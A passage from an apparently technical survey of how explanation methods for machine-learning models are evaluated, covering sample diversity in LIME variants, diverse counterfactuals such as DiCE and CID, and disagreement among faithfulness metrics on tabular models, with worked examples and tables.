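- **Diversity:** the samples should spread in many directions, reach different classes and explore all the nearby decision boundaries.
- **Locality:** the samples should stay close to the original input, so that they remain relevant to its prediction.

Improving one of these properties can worsen another. A sampler that always returned the original row would be perfectly local and realistic, but its samples would have no diversity. Moving a row into another class often requires a large change, which reduces locality. Diversity can also conflict with alignment, because a sampler has few realistic ways to vary a row when columns are near-duplicates of each other.

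Ademi and colleagues measure diversity in two ways, both based on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a set of outcomes spreads. The first uses the predicted classes. With $p(c)$ the share of samples that the model puts in class $c$,

$$E_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The value is 0 if every sample gets the same class, and with two classes it peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when half the samples fall in each.

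The second measure uses the predicted probabilities. With $q(s)$ the density of samples whose score is $s$,

$$E_{\text{soft}} = -\int_0^1 q(s)\,\ln q(s)\,ds$$

The differential entropy of the scores has a maximum of 0, reached when they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and becomes more negative as the scores bunch together. Scores spread evenly between 0.55 and 0.95 give $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$, and scores spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95 give $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$. In a two-class problem, all the samples in both sets belong to the same class, so the class entropy of each set is 0. Differential entropy is therefore the better guide to what a surrogate fitted to probabilities can learn.

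The next table gives the class entropy of three sets of evenly spread samples for the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.6. The last column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's decisions, coded as 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval.

| Samples within | Debt ratios covered | Share approved | Class entropy (nats) | Surrogate's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
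| ±0.2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 25% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| ±0.6 | 0 to 1.20 | 42% | 0.68 | 1.2 |

The narrowest set misses the rule, and its entropy of 0 correctly identifies it as a poor set. The widest set has the highest entropy but isn't the best, because it includes people with no debt and people whose payments exceed their income. The lender may treat both groups by rules that don't apply to this applicant.

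Suppose the model also denies credit to anyone with a ratio below 0.1, for having too little credit history. The widest set still has the highest entropy, at 0.64, but its slope falls from 1.2 to 0.8. A rule for people with hardly any debt has changed the explanation of this applicant's denial by almost a third. The slope from the ±0.2 set doesn't change.

Entropy also doesn't show which columns produced the variety. If the table also contained income, samples that differed only in debt ratio could reach the maximum entropy of 0.69, but an explainer could learn nothing about income from them. An evaluator should therefore also check that every column varies.

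### The POMELO experiments on images

Ademi and colleagues tested their ideas on portrait photographs of celebrities, using a neural network that sorts them into five hair-colour classes: blond, black, grey, brown and bald. LIME divides an image into segments, which it treats like the columns of a table, and usually overwrites random segments with black, grey, a blur or the segment's average colour. Instead of overwriting segments, POMELO uses a generative model, trained on similar photographs, to alter the whole picture. The researchers tried a *normalizing flow*, which converts a picture to a simpler numerical code and back, and a *diffusion model*, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it. For comparison, they also tried a third sampler that used diffusion to repaint only some of the segments.

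The alignment score measures how far the samples are from the training photographs in the internal features of a trained network. Lower scores mean more realistic samples.

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 398 |
| Unaltered photographs | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Repainted segments | 418 |
| Average colour | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey segments | 611 |
| Unrelated pictures (the CIFAR-10 dataset) | 640 |
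| Black segments | 717 |

By this score, a portrait with black patches is less like the training photographs than a picture from CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles.

Samples from the diffusion model had the highest diversity, 1.48. This must be the class entropy, which has a maximum of 1.61 nats with five classes, since the other measure can't exceed 0. Replacing segments with black did badly on both diversity and locality, partly because the network tended to classify the blackened portraits as having black hair. The replacement value itself pushed the prediction towards one class, which could also happen in a table if an explainer replaced incomes with zero.

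Ademi and colleagues describe an even spread of samples over the classes as the ideal. This seems too demanding for a local explanation. Explaining the classification of someone whose hair is between brown and black doesn't require equal numbers of bald and blond variants, and an applicant to whom a model assigns a 99% probability of approval may have no realistic neighbours that it would deny.

Explanations based on samples from the generative models overlapped more with outlines that people had drawn around the hair, but this shows plausibility rather than faithfulness. The normalizing flow did best on this test, although the diffusion model's samples were more diverse. On deletion and insertion tests, each sampler did best when the test replaced pixels the same way the sampler did. Ademi and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from these results and took them as a sign that the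 field needs other faithfulness metrics.

### Surrogate error depends on the test samples

Studies of tabular samplers seldom report entropy. They usually report *surrogate error*, which is how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's on a set of test samples. With $g$ the surrogate and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the test samples, the root mean square error is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(g(z_i) - s(z_i)\bigr)^2}$$

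Lower values are better, but they depend heavily on where the test samples come from. The table below shows results for the three debt-ratio surrogates, each tested on all three ranges with the original rule and no lower limit.

| Surrogate trained on | Error within ±0.05 | Error within ±0.2 | Error within ±0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | **0** | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| ±0.2 | 0.26 | **0.29** | 0.63 |
| ±0.6 | 0.42 | 0.38 | **0.26** |

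Each surrogate has the lowest error of the three on the range it was trained on, because the fitting procedure picks the straight line with the smallest squared error on the training samples. The worst of the three explanations, which gives the debt ratio no importance, is the only one that fits its samples perfectly. Samples that all get the same prediction are easy to fit, so a low surrogate error can be a sign of low diversity.

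Burger found a similar dependence in an experiment with two columns and a neural network, where the 50 rows to explain all lay close to the decision boundary. The surrogates' mean squared error averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the row. With the noise Burger used, only about 4% of samples fall that close, so the errors there have little effect on the overall average. The surrogates' error was 74% lower than that of a constant guess over the whole neighbourhood, but only 26% lower near the row, where a local explanation should be most accurate.

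Different explanations can also have similar surrogate errors, which gives an evaluator who looks only at the error little reason to prefer one to another. In another of Burger's experiments, on 250 rows of Adult Income, changing how LIME drew its samples changed the coefficients without a comparable change in error on held-out samples.

### Variants that change the sampling

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LIME, many of them to its sampling. **LEMON** (2023) samples inside a ball centred on the row being explained, picking a random direction and then a random distance up to a maximum. LIME instead samples the whole table and gives distant samples less weight. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2026) introduced **HF-LIME**, which keeps LEMON's sampling but replaces the straight-line surrogate with one made of joined line segments.

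Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five medical, credit and wine datasets, with three kinds of classifier and six neighbourhood widths. On average, LEMON's surrogate error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. Only the 47% reduction isolates the effect of sampling. HF-LIME uses the same samples as LEMON, so the 32% reduction comes from its more flexible surrogate, and the 64.8% reduction combines both effects.

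The test also favoured the newer methods, because Shrestha and colleagues drew the 50,000 test samples for each row from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME train on. LIME did so badly in some settings that the averages are hard to interpret. For a neural network on the breast cancer data, LIME's error at the default width was 0.985, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5.

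One of LEMON's results shows that a low error can be misleading. For a naive Bayes classifier on the breast cancer data, the error rose from 0.006 to 0.263 as the width grew from 0.1 to 1, but dropped to 0.001 at LIME's default width of about 4.2. A linear surrogate should fit a larger neighbourhood less well. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the classifier gives nearly every sample in such a large ball the same probability, so even a constant surrogate would have a low error.

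**GLIME**, from Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, addresses the waste in LIME's weighting. For an image with 20 segments and LIME's default width for images, a sample that keeps half of the segments has a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so it contributes nothing. One version of GLIME builds the weights into the sampling, by keeping each feature with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width. Tan and colleagues prove that this version converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples. But efficient sampling doesn't guarantee diversity. At a width of 0.5, the probability is 98.2%, so about 70% of the samples of a row with 20 features would be exact copies of it. Another version draws noise around the input itself and needs no baseline.

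**CVAE-LIME** (Yasui and Sato, 2025, *Improving Local Fidelity and Interpretability of LIME*) draws its samples from a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. It changes nothing else in LIME, which makes it a good design for testing a sampler, because any difference in the explanations must come from the samples.

**ABLE** goes furthest in making sure that the samples include both classes. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, argue that if a row is far from the decision boundary, random samples near it may all fall on one side, and a surrogate can match every one of them without lining up with the boundary. ABLE works as follows:

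1. Add a little random noise to the row to get 150 neighbours.
2. For each neighbour, search for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction.
3. From the flipped point, search for the smallest change that flips the prediction back.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the resulting pairs, which lie just either side of the boundary.

For a two-class model, half of the training samples fall in each class, so the class entropy is always 0.69, its maximum. In the debt-ratio example, ABLE would find pairs on either side of 0.5 even for an applicant at 0.95, where samples within ±0.2 would all be denials.

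The drawback is a loss of locality, since the pairs for that applicant are far from 0.95. They show what separates denials from approvals, not how the score responds to small changes near the applicant. The pairs may also be unrealistic, because Khadka and colleagues code categories as whole numbers, and adding noise can produce a value between two categories.

One evaluation compared ABLE with four other methods on six tabular datasets, using three neural networks for each. The measure was $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. The best version of ABLE averaged 0.906, while LIME and GLIME both averaged 0.502. LIME scored higher than ABLE in some cases, such as one network on Adult Income, where LIME reached 0.946 and the best version of ABLE reached 0.874.

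This comparison has a serious flaw because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test samples lay within a small radius of the row, where many neural networks are close to linear, while LIME's covered a much larger region. $R^2$ also depends on how much the test outputs vary. When each surrogate for the debt ratio is tested on its own samples, the ±0.2 surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.56 and the ±0.6 surrogate has 0.73, although the second is less relevant to the applicant. ABLE's higher average is therefore weak evidence that its attributions are more faithful.

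### Whether more diversity means more faithfulness

None of these studies shows that more diverse samples make explanations more faithful. LEMON and GLIME mainly make the samples more local or the sampling more efficient. ABLE increases class diversity, but it also changes the kind of surrogate and the region the surrogate describes. The samplers in the POMELO experiments differ in alignment, diversity and locality at once, so nobody can tell which property made an explanation better.

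The closest evidence on the spread of predictions comes from images. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) measured what share of the range from 0 to the original image's score the samples' predictions covered, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end. For a photograph of a hyena, using 200 segments instead of 50 reduced this share, and LIME's importances became tiny and nearly equal. Random sampling switches off about half of the segments in each sample, and with many segments this proportion hardly varies, so the model's outputs can become very similar.

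Rashid and colleagues therefore first choose how many segments to keep, with every number equally likely, and then adjust the weights to correct for oversampling rare cases. They explain convincingly why a narrow range of outputs leaves a surrogate with little to fit. But in the hyena example, the segment size changed along with the range of outputs, and smaller segments should have smaller importances anyway. Clearly separated importances also aren't necessarily correct.

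How researchers evaluate LIME variants makes the question harder to settle. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the variants they surveyed had no public code, that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, and that authors often chose metrics that confirmed their contribution.

A convincing test would keep the surrogate, the typical distance from the row and the realism of the samples fixed, and change only how varied the model's outputs are. It would then compare the attributions with a known correct answer instead of with the model's output on more samples from the same source. Until someone runs such a test, the entropy measures are best used to reject samples with almost no variation, as with the applicant whose samples were all denied credit. They don't justify preferring an entropy of 0.68 to one of 0.56.

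## Diversity of the counterfactuals, examples and explanations that are returned

When an explainer returns several items for one prediction, diversity can also mean how much those items differ. This is separate from the diversity of the perturbed samples that an explainer such as LIME learns from. The items are usually counterfactuals, which are changed versions of a row that receive a different prediction. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that earning 10,000 more would have led to approval. If the applicant can't earn that much more, a second counterfactual with 11,000 more doesn't help, but one with a smaller loan might.

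In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced DiCE, a method for producing varied sets of counterfactuals. They point out that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model, because each one reports the model's own output on a particular row. A set of counterfactuals can therefore become more varied without becoming less truthful, which isn't the case for feature importances.

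### Three measures of a returned set

The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs. For $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$,

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)$$

Mothilal and colleagues calculate the distance between two counterfactuals separately for numerical and categorical columns. For numerical columns, they divide each difference by the column's median absolute deviation to remove the effect of units. For categorical columns, the distance is the share of columns whose values differ.

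Another measure counts the pairs that are further apart than a chosen threshold. Both measures appear in an online catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre. The catalogue accompanies *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026).

DiCE itself uses a determinant, a single number calculated from a square table of similarities:

$$\text{diversity} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}$$

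For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, this equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. A distance of 1 gives 0.75, a distance of 0.1 gives about 0.17, and two identical counterfactuals give 0. With three counterfactuals, the measures can disagree about which set is more diverse:

| Set of three | Distances between pairs | Average distance | Pairs more than 0.4 apart | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, one far away | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
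| Evenly spread | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.26 |

The average ranks the first set higher, although that set gives the applicant only two different options. The determinant is 0 whenever a set contains a duplicate, so it is a better guide than the average to the number of distinct alternatives. The threshold count ranks the second set higher, but would rank the first higher if the threshold were 0.6.

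DiCE searches for the whole set at once, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{loss}(c_i) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\det(K)$$

The loss is large for rows that fail to change the prediction, the middle term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original row $x$, and the last term spreads them out. The default weights are $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on this objective.

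In tests with neural networks on four tabular datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were distinct and changed the prediction. As the sets of counterfactuals grew, methods without a diversity term more often returned duplicates or examples that left the prediction unchanged. On the LendingClub loan dataset, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse in the numerical columns as those of the other methods. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original row.

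Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a set of counterfactuals shows where the model's decisions change. They took 1,000 random points near the original row and gave each one the class of its nearest neighbour among that row and its counterfactuals. They then compared these classes with the model's predictions. With at most ten counterfactuals, this method was about as accurate as LIME's surrogate, which was trained on 5,000 samples. The test is more informative about faithfulness than any of the three diversity measures because it compares the set with the model.

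### Separate measures for examples and attributions

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use diversity only for explainers that return examples, such as typical members of a class. They pair it with *non-representativeness*. For a set $E$ of $N$ examples that illustrate the prediction $y^*$ of a model $f$,

$$\text{NR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in E} \ell\bigl(y^*, f(x)\bigr) \qquad\quad D = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x_i \neq x_j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

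where $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for an example is from $y^*$. Low non-representativeness means that the model treats the examples like the prediction they illustrate. The diversity score $D$ grows with the size of the set, because it divides the sum over all pairs by the number of examples rather than the number of pairs. At an average distance of 1, two examples score 0.5 and six score 2.5, so only sets of equal size are comparable.

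Their experiment used images of rotated handwritten digits, with three methods each choosing six examples per digit:

| Method | Diversity | Non-representativeness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoDash | 11.01 | 0.70 |
| MMD | 9.59 | 0.30 |
| K-medoids | 8.81 | 0.04 |

More diverse examples were less representative. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez consider both kinds useful. A reader could infer accurate but narrow rules from the k-medoids examples, such as that a 4 is open at the top. MMD's examples include a closed 4, and ProtoDash's suggest that the model may confuse 4 with 5. But anyone who chose a method by diversity alone would pick the one whose examples fit the predictions worst.

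For feature attributions, they drop diversity because they think metrics have to suit the form of the explanation. A set of examples consists of rows, which can be near or far from each other, but an attribution vector is a single list of numbers about one row. Their main replacement, *monotonicity*, is the rank correlation between the sizes of the features' attributions and the expected prediction error when each feature's value is unknown. *Non-sensitivity* counts the features that are wrongly given a zero or nonzero attribution. On a formula with six inputs, two of them unused, plain gradients had a monotonicity of 0.99 and random attributions 0.12. The random attributions also gave importance to both unused inputs, which none of the real explainers did.

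### Importances calculated from counterfactuals

The diversity of counterfactuals can affect feature attributions, because some explainers calculate attributions from sets of counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) scores each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. If six of eight counterfactuals change an applicant's income, income scores 0.75.

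This score ignores how much a feature changes. In one example, the model predicts class 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \ge 0.5$, and the row is (1, 1). Lowering $x_1$ alone below 0.89 or $x_2$ alone below 0.5 changes the class. DiCE's counterfactuals gave the two features almost equal importance, 0.975 and 0.967, while LIME gave them 0.34 and 0.07.

Diversity can also give importance to a feature that has no effect on the predicted class. Suppose again that the credit model predicts repayment when the score is above 0.5. The applicant (1, 1, 1) has only two counterfactuals, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), because the prediction changes only when both forms of security are removed. Returning only the first gives importances of (1, 1, 0). Returning both gives (1, 1, 0.5), although the job never affects this model's predictions.

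DiCE's objective favours the second result. If distance is the share of features changed, two copies of (0, 0, 1) have a determinant of 0, while the two different counterfactuals have a determinant of 0.44. Their extra distance from the applicant adds a penalty of only 0.08. To remove needless changes, Mothilal and colleagues restore slightly changed features to their original values as long as the prediction stays changed. But they do this only for numerical columns, so it wouldn't restore the job.

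### Whether a more varied set changes the ranking

On German Credit, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found correlations below 0.25 between DiCE's feature importances and those of LIME or SHAP, and the correlation could turn negative as the number of counterfactuals grew. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th out of 20 were DiCE's top two for 98% of the rows. Larger, more varied sets change features that the first few counterfactuals did not. Counterfactuals from a method with no diversity term agreed better with LIME and SHAP, but this method also searched for each counterfactual separately, so the diversity term may not be the only cause of the difference.

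Raising the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 1.0 hardly changed the resulting importances, which had correlations above 0.96. The researchers conclude that the importances are robust to this setting. That is fair for the range they tried, but they didn't test a weight of zero.

Requiring several different counterfactuals also distorts a test that the same researchers apply to LIME and SHAP. They let the generator change only one top-ranked feature, and define that feature's *necessity* as the share of the requested counterfactuals it finds. On German Credit, top features often scored below 30%, while the features outside the top three scored almost 100%, but this compares one feature with seventeen that could all change together. A yes/no column also has only one other value, so it can supply at most one of eight distinct counterfactuals and can't score above 12.5%, however much the model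 relies on it. Results for a single counterfactual avoid this limit.

### CID and its faithfulness results

*CID* uses altered rows that fail to change the prediction as well as those that succeed. It works as follows:

1. Generate 50 altered rows that change the model's prediction and 50 that don't.
2. For each numerical feature, estimate how its values are distributed in each group, as two smooth curves $p$ and $q$.
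3. Calculate how little the curves overlap, and use the result as the feature's importance:

$$\text{importance} = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}$$

If incomes are spread evenly from 20,000 to 40,000 in one group and from 30,000 to 50,000 in the other, the curves share an area of 0.5 and together cover 1.5. The importance of income is then 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

The paper compares CID with DiCE's importances, SHAP and LIME, using a logistic regression on Diabetes and a random forest on Heart. To remove a feature, it replaces the feature's value with the column's mean.

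| Explainer | Diabetes, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Diabetes, sufficiency (lower is better) | Heart, comprehensiveness | Heart, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 ± 0.26 | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 2.21 ± 0.14 |
| DiCE | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 2.72 ± 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 2.70 ± 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.82 ± 0.08 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |

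CID leads on Diabetes and ties with LIME on Heart. The Heart values exceed 1, so they can't be the averages of probability differences that the paper's formulas imply. They may be sums over the removal steps, in which case the order of the explainers still holds.

CID's lead over SHAP on Diabetes is puzzling because no explainer could beat SHAP on this test if SHAP used the average row as its baseline and the evaluator ranked features by signed value. As in Chen and colleagues' test on loan defaults, the Shapley values of a logistic regression, measured from that baseline, equal the falls in log-odds when features take their mean values. Removing features in descending order of signed value therefore lowers the score as far as possible at every step. SHAP probably lost because the evaluator ranked features by absolute value, which can penalise a correct explanation, as with the missed payment.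 If so, the result is little evidence of whether CID describes the model better.

CID also depends heavily on how it generates the altered rows. Replacing random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, lowered comprehensiveness on Diabetes from 0.54 to 0.12. Feature agreement between the two versions' top four features was only 0.16, whereas two random sets of four from the table's eight columns would average 0.5. Either the two versions rank almost entirely different features highest, or the agreement score counted more than shared features.

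This change of generator doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either. CID's standard version uses random sampling from the DiCE software, while the determinant is part of the gradient-based generator, as the code in InterpretML's *dice pytorch* shows. None of these studies varied only the diversity of the set and measured the faithfulness of the resulting importances, which would settle the question.

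### Choosing a varied set of rows to show

Variety can also help when someone wants to understand a whole model from a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called *submodular pick* that chooses which rows to show. With $W_{ij}$ the absolute attribution of feature $j$ for row $i$, each feature has an overall importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, and a set of rows $V$ has the coverage

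$$c(V) = \sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]\, I_j$$

Suppose the explanations for applicants A and B both name income and debt, the one for C names only age, and every named feature has an attribution of 1. Income and debt then have an overall importance of 1.41 each, and age has 1. Showing A and B gives a coverage of 2.83, but showing A and C gives 3.83, because B names the same features as A. The procedure adds whichever row raises coverage most until it reaches the number of rows the user is willing to read, and is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

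In an experiment with text classifiers, people were much better at choosing the more reliable of two models when they saw explanations selected by submodular pick instead of at random. This supports using submodular pick to choose which explanations to read. But coverage doesn't measure how good the explainer is, because a vector of random numbers gives every feature some importance, so a single row covers every feature.

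### When different rows should get the same explanation

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) requires that different rows never receive identical explanations, a property called *separability*. As a metric, separability is the share of rows, or of pairs of rows, that receive different explanations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses the same word for the gaps between features' scores within one explanation.

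Separability assumes that any two different inputs differ in a way that matters to the model, which is often false. If a model approves everyone with an income above 30,000 and uses no other feature, two applicants with the same income but different ages should get identical explanations. An explainer can score higher on separability here only by reporting a difference that the model doesn't use.

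Identical explanations can still be a useful warning. On the credit model, feature ablation gives (0, 0, 0) both to the applicant with no collateral, guarantor or job and to the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has collateral and a guarantor but no job, although their scores are 0.1 and 0.7. Applicants (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) also share an explanation. Ablation therefore separates 26 of the 28 pairs of rows, while Shapley values separate all 28, although random numbers would too.

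Diversity and faithfulness therefore conflict whenever an evaluator rewards differences without checking that the model causes them. This check is easy for counterfactuals, because running the model shows whether each one changes the prediction, and the evaluator can then prefer the more varied of two valid sets. DFKI's catalogue treats separability as a sign of plausibility, which is safer than treating it as a sign of faithfulness. Where the correct explanations are known, an evaluator can check whether the explainer's explanations differ for the same pairs of rows as the correct ones do. Random explanations fail this test on the income model because they differ between applicants who should get the same explanation.

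## How far faithfulness metrics agree on the same tabular models

On the credit model, the choice of faithfulness metric often determined which explanation ranked first. But that model was built around two redundant features, so it can't show how often metrics conflict on real data. In two studies that tested this directly on tabular classifiers, the metrics that perturb features mostly agreed on the best explanations but not on the order of the rest. In one of these studies, changing a single setting of a metric changed which explanation ranked first.

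### Three metrics on five tables

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), working at the bank Capital One, compared three metrics in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. Two of them were PGI, the average change in the model's score when noise disturbs the top-$k$ features, and the area under the ablation curve, which tracks the model's performance as features are removed in order of importance.

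The third metric, *bottleneck distance*, compares explainers without perturbing anything. It takes every attribution vector an explainer produces for a table, divides the vectors into overlapping slices by model score, groups similar vectors within each slice, and links groups that share rows. This produces a network whose branches and loops begin and end at particular scores. The distance between two explainers depends on how far apart these scores are once the branches and loops of their networks are matched. An explainer's result is its average distance to all the others, and smaller is supposed to be better.

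The tables were Adult Income, German Credit, Spambase (4,601 emails with 57 numerical columns), HAR (10,299 records of human activity with 561 columns) and a synthetic table with 24 columns. Barr and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. They ran Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, with four baselines:

- the column medians;
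- a sample of the training data;
- the five rows nearest to the one being explained;
- five rows from the opposite class.

The study ran each of the 12 combinations three times, alongside a control of random numbers. For logistic regression, it also included the known answer, which is each coefficient multiplied by its input.

Barr and colleagues ranked the explanations by each metric, correlated the rankings, and found "little consensus on the notion of faithfulness". The results were similar with Spearman's coefficient and two versions of Kendall's. Their list of each metric's top three explanations is more informative, because PGI and the ablation measure have identical entries. In the table below, IG stands for integrated gradients.

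| Table | Top three by PGI and by ablation | Top three by bottleneck distance | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Deep SHAP, opposite class; IG, opposite class; IG, training | Deep SHAP, nearest; Deep SHAP, median; IG, nearest | 0 |
| German Credit | Kernel SHAP, training; Kernel SHAP, opposite class; Deep SHAP, opposite class | Deep SHAP, opposite class; IG, nearest; Kernel SHAP, training | 2 |
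| Adult Income | Deep SHAP, opposite class; IG, opposite class; IG, training | Deep SHAP, median; Deep SHAP, nearest; Deep SHAP, opposite class | 1 |
| Spambase | IG, opposite class; Deep SHAP, opposite class; Kernel SHAP, opposite class | Deep SHAP, median; Deep SHAP, training; IG, opposite class | 1 |
| HAR | IG, opposite class; IG, training; Deep SHAP, opposite class | Kernel SHAP, opposite class; Kernel SHAP, training; Kernel SHAP, median | 0 |

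PGI and ablation choose the same explanation for each of the 15 top-three places. Two random rankings of 12 explanations would have the same top three in the same order only once in 1,320 tries, so this match is very unlikely to be luck. It could come from an error in the list, since Barr and colleagues say the opposite-class baseline appears there 24 times, but it appears 26 times. If the list is right, PGI and ablation can disagree only below third place, and someone who wants only the best explanation could use either.

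The list also suggests that the baseline matters more than the explainer. The opposite-class baseline appears in 11 of the 15 entries, while the most common explainer, integrated gradients, appears in seven.

Bottleneck distance shares four of its 15 choices with the other two metrics. Random choices would share 3.75 on average, so there is no sign of agreement beyond chance. But this is weak evidence that faithfulness metrics conflict, because bottleneck distance measures how much an explanation resembles the other candidates. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, it would probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates were poor. With only two candidates, it produces a tie, because each is equally far from the other.

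### Swapping correct explanations between rows

Barr and colleagues also tested the metrics on deliberately damaged explanations. They took the known correct explanations for the logistic regression on the synthetic table and shuffled them among a growing share of the rows, from none to all. A shuffled explanation belongs to a different row's prediction, so a valid metric's score should worsen steadily as the share grows. Only the ablation measure's score did, while bottleneck distance didn't change until the share reached 75% and PGI didn't move steadily in one direction.

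This result supports the ablation measure, but PGI had little chance of passing. In a logistic regression, noise on a given feature changes the log-odds by the same average amount on every row. Shuffling the explanations across rows only changes which row gets which set of disturbed features, so the average change in log-odds over the table stays the same.

Suppose the log-odds are $2x_1 + x_2$ and the dataset has two rows, (0.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.2). The contributions are (0.4, 1.0) in the first row and (2.0, 0.2) in the second, so the correct top feature is $x_2$ for the first row and $x_1$ for the second. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the log-odds by 0.16 on average when it is added to $x_1$ and by 0.08 when it is added to $x_2$. The next table compares this with setting the top feature to zero.

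| Explanations | Average change from noise | Average change from removal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.08 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.12 | (1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Swapped | (0.16 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.12 | (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3 |

Removing features reveals when an explanation has been swapped for another row's, but adding noise to them does not. Because PGI uses probabilities instead of log-odds, the swap can still change its value slightly, though not in a consistent direction. The experiment therefore shows that PGI is a poor test of whether an explanation belongs to the right row when the model is linear. The result is much weaker evidence about neural networks, because their sensitivity to each feature varies from row to row.

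### How the settings change the winner

PGI requires a choice of $k$, and no theory determines what it should be. Barr and colleagues varied it on Spambase, using the neural network and integrated gradients with each of the four baselines. The opposite-class baseline had the highest PGI up to $k = 11$, the training baseline from 12 to 41, and the median baseline after that. An evaluator could defensibly disturb the top 10%, 30% or 75% of the columns (6, 17 or 43 columns), and would then recommend the opposite-class, training or median baseline, respectively.

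The ranking of the baselines changed when Barr and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with values drawn from the column's own distribution. Under PGI with Gaussian noise, random numbers ranked above integrated gradients with the median baseline.

They attribute this to Gaussian noise, and it could arise from the many zeros in Spambase. Most columns record how often a particular word occurs, and most of these words are missing from most emails, so the median is usually zero. If an email doesn't contain "free", its value equals the baseline and integrated gradients gives that column an attribution of exactly zero. Adding a little noise to the column is like inserting the word, which may change the score a lot. Half the time the noise makes the frequency negative, which is impossible in a real email. A random ranking puts some of these missing words near the top, whereas the median baseline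 puts all of them at the bottom. If so, PGI is partly testing the effect of words that aren't in the email, which the explanation doesn't cover.

Another problem is how to perturb categorical columns. Barr and colleagues add Gaussian noise to numerical features and flip on/off features 30% of the time, and they note that it is hard to balance the two fairly. If flips have larger effects than noise, PGI gives higher scores to explanations that rank on/off features highly, regardless of which features the model relies on.

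The other is encoding, which turns the eight categorical columns of Adult Income into 100 on/off inputs. Removing these inputs one at a time distorts the ablation curve. Performance should fall as features are removed in the order of a good ranking, but without grouping it rose in places. When Barr and colleagues summed the attributions of each column's inputs and removed whole columns, as Hameed and colleagues recommend, the curves were closer to the expected shape. Performance then rose noticeably only when they removed features ranked below the best-ranked column of random numbers, where such changes matter little.

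### Two metrics on 32 tables

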